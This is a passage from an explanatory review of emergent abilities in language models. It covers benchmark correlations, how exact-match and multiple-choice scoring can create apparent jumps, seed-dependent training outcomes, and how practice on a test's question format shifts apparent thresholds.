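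Benchmark scores became more closely related as models improved, up to a point. Sha and Zhao suspected the fall in correlation might only reflect changes in how widely the scores were spread, so they rescaled every benchmark to have the same spread within each window. After rescaling, the downward trend was stronger.

That control doesn't rule out a smooth curve, though. Rescaling scores enlarges the noise along with the real differences, so it doesn't change the correlations. In the table of simulated correlations, the weakest group would still have a correlation of 0.10 after rescaling. The weakest leaderboard models are probably close to chance on the hardest benchmarks, and if so, their scores there are mostly noise. The rise at the top is harder to explain this way. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers of the strongest models concentrate on different abilities, which seems plausible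 and agrees with Krakauer's account.

In another of their datasets, a similar trend was partly a ceiling effect. Among 134 AI agents tested on fixing software, effective dimensionality fell by 28% as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. There was no trend on the 70 of 500 tasks whose scores varied about as much among early agents as among late ones.

### A different sample can reverse the sign

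A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. The correlation was −0.635 in a subset of 188 models, most of them well known, but about +0.5 among all 4,576.

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from −0.71 to −0.54. That range allows only for chance in drawing models of the same kind, so the figure could still be wrong for the wider population if the sample differs from it.

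Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. Their own figures make this doubtful, because adjusting for parameter count changes the correlation only from −0.635 to −0.625 in the subset and from about +0.5 to +0.32 in the full set, leaving a large gap between the two. How the 188 models were chosen and trained must matter more than their size.

In the same subset, the correlation was −0.68 among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among larger ones. Someone with only those two numbers could easily mistake 35 billion parameters for a threshold where the relationship changes, even though the correlation in the whole population is positive.

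Some correlations are more stable across groups. The correlation between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of the seven groups that Sha and Zhao checked.

Correlations are even less reliable when few models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models on several benchmarks of AI agents' safety. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation at least as strong as ±0.5. The correlation between MMLU scores and recognising harmless behaviour also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

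For two unrelated scores, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models and 0.27 for fifteen. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes fifteen models as enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. Supporting a claim about a threshold takes more, because it involves comparing two correlations, each with its own error. With ten models on each side of the threshold, even correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 are not significantly different (p ≈ 0.15).

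These formulas assume that models are independent, which is rarely true. Many leaderboard entries are versions of the same few base models with some extra training, and Sha and Zhao count only about 700 model families behind more than 8,400 evaluations. If a sample of 200 models consists of ten families with twenty near-copies each, its standard error is close to 0.33, the value for ten models, rather than the 0.07 the formula gives for 200. Models from the same company may also share training data and methods. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 with all developers included, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer at a time.

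### The task's own share of the overall score

If the overall score includes the task, part of the correlation between them is automatic. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but 0.90 between a benchmark and Epoch AI's capability index. The second figure is higher partly because the index averages out noise and partly because each benchmark contributes to the index.

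This can produce a threshold pattern by itself. Suppose the overall score is the average of nine completely unrelated tasks, and eight of them have a standard deviation of 5 points in every group. The ninth has a standard deviation of 3 points among weak models, all of it noise, and 20 points among strong ones. Its correlation with the average is

s / √(s² + 8 × 5²)

where s is its own standard deviation. That gives 0.21 among the weak models and 0.82 among the strong ones, although the ninth task has nothing to do with the other eight. Leaving it out of the average brings both correlations to zero.

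### Checks for a claimed threshold

A change in correlation is a reasonable starting point for a closer look. Before anyone calls it a threshold, the claim should pass these checks:

- The overall score leaves out the task in question, along with close relatives such as a translation of it.
- The cut comes from theory or from other models. Otherwise, the p-value allows for the search.
- The slope changes as well as the correlation, and the change is still there when both groups cover an equally wide range of overall scores.
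- The task score stays flat below the cut on a much longer test, or with a continuous metric.
- A curve with a corner predicts the scores of new models better than a smooth curve does. Beating a straight line isn't enough.
- The result doesn't depend on one developer or model family, and near-copies of a model count as one.
- The threshold appears at about the same place in a second set of models.

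The fourth and fifth checks matter most because a smooth curve could pass all the others. Both need plenty of data just below the supposed threshold, so the most useful models to add are those whose scores are close to what guessing would produce.

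## Are the jumps produced by the way answers are scored?

Scoring produces some of the jumps, at least in part. Exact-match scoring can turn steady progress on single tokens into a late, steep rise on whole answers, and this explains GPT-3's arithmetic scores well. Multiple-choice questions have a different scoring problem, and a few jumps still appear under every alternative scoring method researchers have tried.

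In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues made the best-known case that the scoring produces the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like a jump, and BIG-Bench's creators had noticed that loss on a task could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula and tested its predictions.

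### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose that within a family of models, the loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

loss per token = (N/c)^−α

where c and α are positive constants. Loss is −log *p*, so the probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^−α), which rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

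p^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^−α)

Token edit distance is a more lenient score that counts the tokens you would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the right one. This number is about L(1 − p). The table compares the two scores for a ten-token answer.

| Probability of each right token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
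| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score hardly changes. A further rise to 0.9 also removes two mistakes per answer, and the score goes from 3% to 35%.

Mistakes aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get two digits wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, more answers are completely right than p^L implies, but the curve has the same general shape.

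Longer answers make the curve steeper if the horizontal axis is p. If the axis is the logarithm of model size, as in most graphs of jumps, the formula gives the same curve for every length, shifted to the right for longer answers. Making the answer k times as long has the same effect as multiplying c by k^(1/α). *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives the same factor for the delay. With α = 0.5, an answer ten times as long needs a model 100 times as large to reach the same score. So exact match mainly explains why a task looks impossible until models are large. How steeply the score then rises depends on α, which sets how fast mistakes become rarer as models grow.

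GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit the formula surprisingly well. They were about 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. According to the formula, −ln(score) should fall as a power of model size, and the length of the answer cancels out. For these models, −ln(score) is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. The first two values give α ≈ 0.9, and extrapolating from them to 175 billion parameters gives a predicted score of 79%.

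Some of that agreement is luck. A score of 1% on 2,000 problems is only 20 right answers, and four or five more or fewer would move the prediction to between about 75% and 82%. The calculation was also made after the result was known. Still, one smooth curve can pass through all three scores, so an abrupt change between 13 and 175 billion parameters isn't needed to explain them.

Smooth improvement can still be fast. If α is 0.9, the loss on each token of the answer nearly halves whenever the model doubles in size, while pre-training loss falls far more slowly. When accuracy on three-digit answers rises from 8% to 80%, the chance of getting each digit right rises from 43% to 93%, which is also a large improvement.

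### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers or add a pair of four-digit numbers.

Under exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the scores improved gradually instead. The effect of answer length was also roughly as predicted. Each extra digit reduced exact-match scores by about the same factor and increased edit distance by about the same amount.

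They also kept exact-match scoring and generated more test problems. On a 200-question test, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.5%, or one right answer. In the table above, a model with p = 0.5 would get about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of that size. On the larger test sets, every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks.

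These results are good evidence that the smaller models had some ability to do the sums. They are weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because there is a 26-fold gap between the two largest models.

### Which scores show jumps?

If scoring causes jumps, they should appear under some scoring rules and not others. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in BIG-Bench, using the "breakthroughness" formula to find candidate jumps. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible jumps. Wei and colleagues' hand-labelled list of jumping tasks included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the jumps.

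The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common those two metrics are. If nine in ten BIG-Bench tasks used one of them, we would expect about nine in ten jumps to appear under them whatever the cause. Many of the metrics without jumps also look too specialised to provide much evidence. Several measure gender bias, for instance, and can apply to only a few tasks. A better argument is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so if an ability really appeared suddenly, the jump should show up in the other scores too.

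Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that if you search through enough results, some will look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and they count about 40 metrics per task and ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million, but its own figures don't give that total). The true number must be much lower, since hardly any task uses all the metrics, but it is still large enough for chance jumps to be a concern.

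Their remaining BIG-Bench evidence was that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score. Du and colleagues' objection about guessing suggests that this result may show only that most of the models never did better than guessing.

### Jumps made on purpose

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by changing how the models were scored.

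One experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze a picture through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The rebuilding error fell smoothly as the narrow layer got wider. The researchers then invented a score that counted only the pictures with an error below a fixed cutoff, and this score jumped when they chose a suitable cutoff. In another experiment, transformers (the type of network behind language models) classified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved steadily, but the score jumped when it required several characters in a row to be right. The researchers produced a third jump by grading digit-recognising networks of different sizes on whole groups of digits. This jump looked most convincing when they plotted only a few network sizes.

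This proves that a scoring rule can turn smooth progress into a jump, but not that scoring produced the jumps in language models. You can also stretch any score that always rises into a straight line once you know its shape. Edit distance and the Brier score weren't designed to do this, since both existed long before this debate and give credit for being close in a fairly natural sense. But the researchers chose them after seeing the jumps.

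### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had run a similar check a year earlier, on the six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's loss on the right answers improved before its ordinary scores did. This fits the idea that exact match hides progress. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at the same model size where the scores jumped.

Jason Wei gives this more weight in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics. On a task with altered arithmetic rules, the loss was only slightly smoother than the original score. On a task that involves converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss had a large kink. Loss is a continuous metric, and the p^L argument assumes that it falls smoothly on the answers, so the argument can't explain the kink.

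Part of the kink may come from differences in the amount of training text. The LaMDA models with 2 to 29 billion parameters were all trained on about 135 billion tokens, but the one with 69 billion parameters was trained on 292 billion and the largest on 674 billion. Making a model bigger without giving it more text brings diminishing returns, so progress could well have sped up when the amount of text started to grow. This can't fully explain the kink, because the same models improved smoothly on many other tasks.

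On the three multiple-choice tasks, the early improvement in loss may not have reflected real progress. The small models tended to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 and were often confidently wrong. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which raised the average log-probability of both right and wrong options. The two averages separated only at the model size where accuracy rose sharply.

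Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with every metric BIG-Bench provided for them. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer by the words or phrases it shares with the correct one, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to rate how similar the two are. The jumps appeared at the same place under every metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues have a reasonable answer for two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. In their simulations, both metrics dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. The simulations didn't cover BLEURT, and they don't explain the kink in the loss.

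Alpay and Alakkad offer a newer example, but it supports the scoring explanation less than they think. They gave nine models from five companies six problems that each needed two numbers in the answer. Eight models got no problem completely right, and the ninth got all six. Alpay and Alakkad also gave half credit for one correct number, and they say this graded score rose gradually, from 0 to 0.5 to 1.0, before the jump. But the ninth model got the maximum graded score of 6, so the graded score also jumped, from 1.0 to 6.

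### Multiple-choice questions depend on the wrong options too

The p^L formula explains little about jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is usually a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 explanation was that accuracy on a question switches from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable. That is true of one question, but a benchmark score is an average over hundreds. The average jumps only if many questions switch at about the same model size; otherwise it rises gradually.

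In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues looked more closely at how a model's probabilities become a multiple-choice score. The raw probability of the right option involves only that option. Once evaluators rescale the options' probabilities to add up to one, the right option's share also depends on the wrong options, as do the accuracy and Brier score calculated from the shares. The next table shows an invented question whose right answer is B.

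| Model | A | B | C | D | B's share | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 55% | 0.30 | 1 |

The medium model gives the right answer, B, ten times as much probability as the small model does, perhaps because it has learned that a letter should come next. It is no better at telling B from A, so its accuracy and Brier score are the same as the small model's. The large model gives B only three times as much probability as the medium model does, but both scores improve a lot.

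To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested five families of open models, many of them at several points in training, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when results were measured by the log-probability of the right answer. After rescaling, only 40% did. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The scoring methods ranked in much the same order on the other benchmarks. This order held in at least 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

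The last drop comes partly from how rank correlation is calculated. If every model above some level of compute gets a question right and every model below it gets it wrong, compute fully determines the score, yet the rank correlation is above 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of the models. The larger drop, from 90% to 40%, comes before any all-or-nothing scoring, so this doesn't affect it.

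Differences in how probability is spread over the wrong options don't average out over many questions. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, the model gets the question right, but if it is all on one of them, the model gets it wrong. The average probability of the wrong options is 0.2 in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with more compute, which gives some hope of predicting both. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

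This complicates the argument of the 2023 paper, which recommended continuous metrics, such as the Brier score for multiple-choice tasks, as probably better for forecasting. In the later study, the Brier score was, if anything, slightly less closely related to compute than the shares it is calculated from. The raw probability of the right answer follows compute most closely, but it can rise tenfold without the model getting any better at choosing that answer.

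### Measuring very rare successes

Researchers can detect very low scores by adding test questions or by letting the model try each question many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the second method called PassUntil. The model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them are right, with r usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated chance of success is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt gets 0.0002, where an ordinary test would almost certainly give it zero. The researchers stopped after about 100,000 attempts if no answer had been right.

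When r is 1, lucky early successes pull the average estimate up. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the average of 1/K is about 0.007, seven times too high. The method can still distinguish a model that sometimes succeeds from one that never does. At such low rates, a model may also succeed by accident. For a task of guessing films from emojis, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by chance.

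Researchers trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that the smallest often succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts. On three tasks, the success rate then rose with model size roughly as the p^L formula predicts. They fitted that curve to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the score of the largest. One version fitted the average score for the whole test, and another fitted each question separately, partly using the loss on the correct answers.

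| Task | Actual score | Predicted from whole-test average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming problems, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films from emojis, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues highlight the first row, where the question-by-question prediction was off by only 0.05% of the score. The error in the last row was 19%. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so the predictions didn't have to extend far beyond the smaller models. Still, Hu and colleagues predicted the score that people want to know, which rescoring can't do. They object to changing the metric because a smooth edit distance doesn't explain why exact match rises sharply when it does.

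Some tasks didn't follow the formula even with the finer measurements. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates grew increasingly faster than the formula's curve, which they call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded, so they couldn't tell. Each task had only 20 questions, and in the three uncertain cases some small models may really have a success rate of zero.

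The acceleration doesn't fit well with one popular explanation of jumps, that the tasks need several steps and the model has to get them all right. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula at its own rate, success on the whole task slows down compared with the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits progress. They suspect that the model acquires a second, better way of solving the task, but call their own check of this superficial.

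PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that keeps guessing will soon be right. Those tests need more questions or a continuous metric. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics on MMLU, and the take-off remained.

### When only the whole answer counts

Even if smoother scores removed every jump, exact match would often still be the right score. Jason Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, which is 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it's no more useful to the person asking, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

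The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short time. Both measurements are correct. Which one matters depends on whether the task has a threshold for success, and a lot of real work does. A long piece of reasoning can fail because of one bad step. If a task requires 100 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it will complete 37%, and at 99.9% it will complete 90%.

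That calculation is probably too harsh for current AI agents, which can run their code, notice an error and try again. One bad step then no longer ruins the whole attempt, and success depends on how often the agent catches its mistakes. This could make the rise earlier or gentler, but an improvement in checking could also raise scores quickly on many long tasks at once.

Barak also argues that to use the p^L formula in advance, you have to know a task's steps and how well models do on each. For many tasks, nobody knows this until a model has solved them. So you might predict the next model's loss very accurately and still have no idea which new tasks it will be able to do.

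Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) question whether the abilities we care about are smooth functions of token probabilities, and point out that the argument presupposes a scaling law. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that arguing about metrics misses what matters, which is how simple components together produce abilities that none of them has.

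Jason Wei suggests a fairer test of smooth metrics, which is whether they can predict when exact-match scores will jump. Wei thought a metric that could do this would be very valuable, but had seen no substantial evidence of one when writing the reply. Hu and colleagues had a small success of this kind when they used loss to help predict exact-match scores over a short range of model sizes.

### What a scoring rule can't do

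The scoring explanation has limits. A score that always rises with the model's chance of getting a token right can delay a rise or make it look steeper, but it can't turn a rise into a fall. Jason Wei points to tasks on which results got worse over several model sizes and then rose sharply. On a task with written answers, exact match can't create that pattern out of steady improvement, so something about the models' answers must have got worse first. Multiple-choice tasks are less clear-cut, because a wrong option can temporarily gain probability faster than the right one.

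Scoring also can't explain why models that differ only in their random seed sometimes fall into two separate groups on the same task, since they are all scored the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, which is a more modest claim than their title suggests. They wrote that the paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they accepted that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

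The evidence so far against a sudden change is strong for GPT-3's arithmetic, where edit distance, larger tests and the shape of the exact-match scores all support gradual improvement. It is much weaker for the phonetic-alphabet task, where the loss curve itself bends. For most of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei and colleagues' list, the published graphs are not enough to settle the question, because they show only a handful of models, often on small tests and under one score. Most of the model outputs needed to rescore these tasks were never released, and Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were closed to outsiders when Schaeffer and colleagues did their work. The same checks are much easier on newer open models with public checkpoints, but a task that jumped in PaLM may not jump in them.

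## Why do models with the same overall score differ on the same task?

Models with about the same overall score often perform differently on the same task, which suggests that doing a task takes more than passing some overall level. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index but far apart on the mock AIME. Gaps like this could come from luck in training, practice with the kind of question on the test, different strengths that produce similar overall scores, or the way the tester writes the prompt.

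### Runs that differ only in luck

The random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studies hundreds of small models that were trained identically except for the seed.

One task was addition. The researchers trained 200 models of each size on sums of up to 35 digits, with the answer written from the last digit to the first, then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers. All the models of the smallest size failed. At many of the larger sizes, exact-match scores fell into a low group and a high group.

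On a counting task, with 250 models of each size, the scores also split into successful and failed runs. As the networks got wider, the average score fell for a while and then rose again, but the average among successful runs kept rising. The overall average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A task score can therefore get worse over several model sizes even as the successful runs improve.

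In a third experiment, 80 models in each setup learned to turn statements into questions. Their training questions were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. The test used sentences where only the second rule works, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each model consistently applied one rule.

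### How gradual odds turn into a jump

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a graph of their scores shows, for each size, only one of the scores that training a model of that size could have produced. In the invented example below, a training run either fails and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 80%, and the share of successful runs grows steadily with model size.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
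|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Average score of all runs | 0% | 8% | 20% | 32% | 48% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| One run per size, first developer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| One run per size, second developer | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first developer would report a jump between sizes 4 and 5. The second would probably call the task noisy, though nothing special happens at size 5 in either case.

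With all eight sizes, the chance of a single clean jump is about 46%, and otherwise the scores go up and down. With only sizes 1, 3, 6 and 8, the chance of a clean jump rises to 94%. Early model families came in few sizes, so their graphs would rarely have shown that luck was involved.

In practice, successful runs also improve as models get larger. On the addition task, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, with one exception, while the most common score jumped from low to high.

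The exception looks like a real threshold. With two layers, hardly any model could add the longer numbers, but with three layers, a group of highly successful models suddenly appeared. On the counting task, single-layer models never succeeded at the longer length, however wide they were. The researchers conclude that a task needs some minimum capacity, well below the size at which most runs succeed, and that success becomes more likely as models grow beyond that minimum.

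The odds can also change abruptly. When the researchers varied the mixture of training sentences in the grammar experiment instead of the model's size, the average over all 80 runs rose from near zero to about 80% between one mixture and the next.

### Eighty versions of one language model

Training a full language model 80 times would cost too much, so to test MMLU the team started from the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained the model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

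When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the models split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better at 10%.

A score of 0% on four-option questions is much worse than guessing. The models in the low group weren't producing valid answers, and many in the high group did little more than guess. The experiment is therefore good evidence that luck can decide whether a model learns to answer in the required format, but much weaker evidence that luck decides what a model knows.

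The team checked whether accuracy scoring had created the two groups. For MMLU, they applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on the answers, which is a continuous metric. The test measures the largest gap between the data and the closest single-peaked distribution. With 10% questions, the gap was larger than chance would produce in one in a thousand single-peaked samples (p < 0.001). The addition models also stayed in two groups when the team scored them by their loss on the worst token in each answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation. These results don't rule out a failure to learn the format, because a model that doesn't expect to answer with a letter will give every letter a low probability.

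The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. So even an exact measurement of a model's overall loss would not have shown clearly which group the model belonged to.

### How much luck is there in larger models?

Evidence from larger models is limited and mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes pre-training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of text with eight seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between runs on several benchmarks, even when the text order was the same, but HellaSwag scores and perplexity were fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs had average task scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

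An average can be stable because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks cancel out. Three runs are also too few to rule out that some runs succeed at a task and others fail. If one run in four fails, all three will succeed 42% of the time.

Formatting can still depend on the random seed in a much larger model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three random seeds. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, but the share of questions on which they left out the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

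Ordinary text prediction may depend less on the random seed in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models grew more alike early in training, then less alike. Later, the similarity slowly recovered, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones.

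Luck also fits badly with the earlier result that Du and colleagues' three models, each from a single training run, began to beat chance on MMLU at about the same loss. If the timing were mostly random, we would expect those losses to differ more.

### Practice with the test's kind of question

Luck can't explain why newer models as a group outscore older ones trained with the same amount of compute, but practice might. A model that has never seen a benchmark's questions may still have seen thousands of similar ones, because some developers now include instructions and question-and-answer text in pre-training, or choose training text by its effect on benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

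They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. Around then, developers' reports had begun to mention such practices. To compare models at equal compute, the team fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is chance level, C is training compute, and c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

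The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested them all again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and some went from chance level to well above it.

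Fine-tuning older models also reproduced the lead. Fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, about the same lead the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference.

Much of newer models' lead over older ones on MMLU seems to come from the question format. MMLU lists the options and asks for a letter. In cloze format, the model doesn't see the list, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in each format, in percentage points.

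| Benchmark | Cloze format | Lettered options | Lettered options, after fine-tuning all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The gaps in the first and last columns aren't statistically significant. If the newer models simply knew more, they should have led in cloze format too.

The case is weaker for GSM8K, which has no lettered options. Fine-tuning used about 200 million tokens of maths problems, enough to teach the older models some mathematics as well as the style of question. So equal scores after fine-tuning don't show that the models were equally good at maths before it.

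### A threshold that moves with practice

Fine-tuning also changed how the model families compared. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 at similar compute on both benchmarks, and every Pythia model scored around chance, so making Pythia bigger seemed not to help. After fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same trend.

The compute at which MMLU scores started to rise also shifted. The team tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and refitted the formula each time. They also fitted a straight line, with no flat part, against the logarithm of compute.

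| Practice questions seen | Compute at take-off (operations) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

The threshold dropped by a factor of 23, from about the compute of Pythia-6.9B to about that of Pythia-410M. With some practice, most of these models could already do better than chance on MMLU. The straight line fits better partly just because scores take off earlier, which leaves fewer models on the flat part of the curve.

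The way MMLU was scored can't account for this. The take-off still appeared in the original models under the Brier score, and it moved during fine-tuning while the metric stayed the same.

If unequal practice makes models with similar overall scores differ on single tasks, giving them equal practice should bring their results closer together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned a separate copy of each for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all.

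Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about the order of 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning and still disagreed about 12% after. A single component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores after fine-tuning, so a model's overall score became a better guide to its score on each task.

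A similar effect shows up in reasoning models. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained further to reason, whose published scores were 27 points higher on average. They then trained every model on the benchmark itself with reinforcement learning, using the answer to only one question. For the other questions, they rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap nearly vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 model kept a lead.

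Models trained on a benchmark's own questions did almost as well on a held-out half of the test, which suggests they weren't just memorizing answers. But the extra training may have taught the base model more than the format. It may also have taught the model to use its existing knowledge more reliably, which many people would count as part of ability.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune should compare how models score after training on the task, while someone who wants to know what a model will do today should test it as it is.

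### Equal totals can hide different strengths

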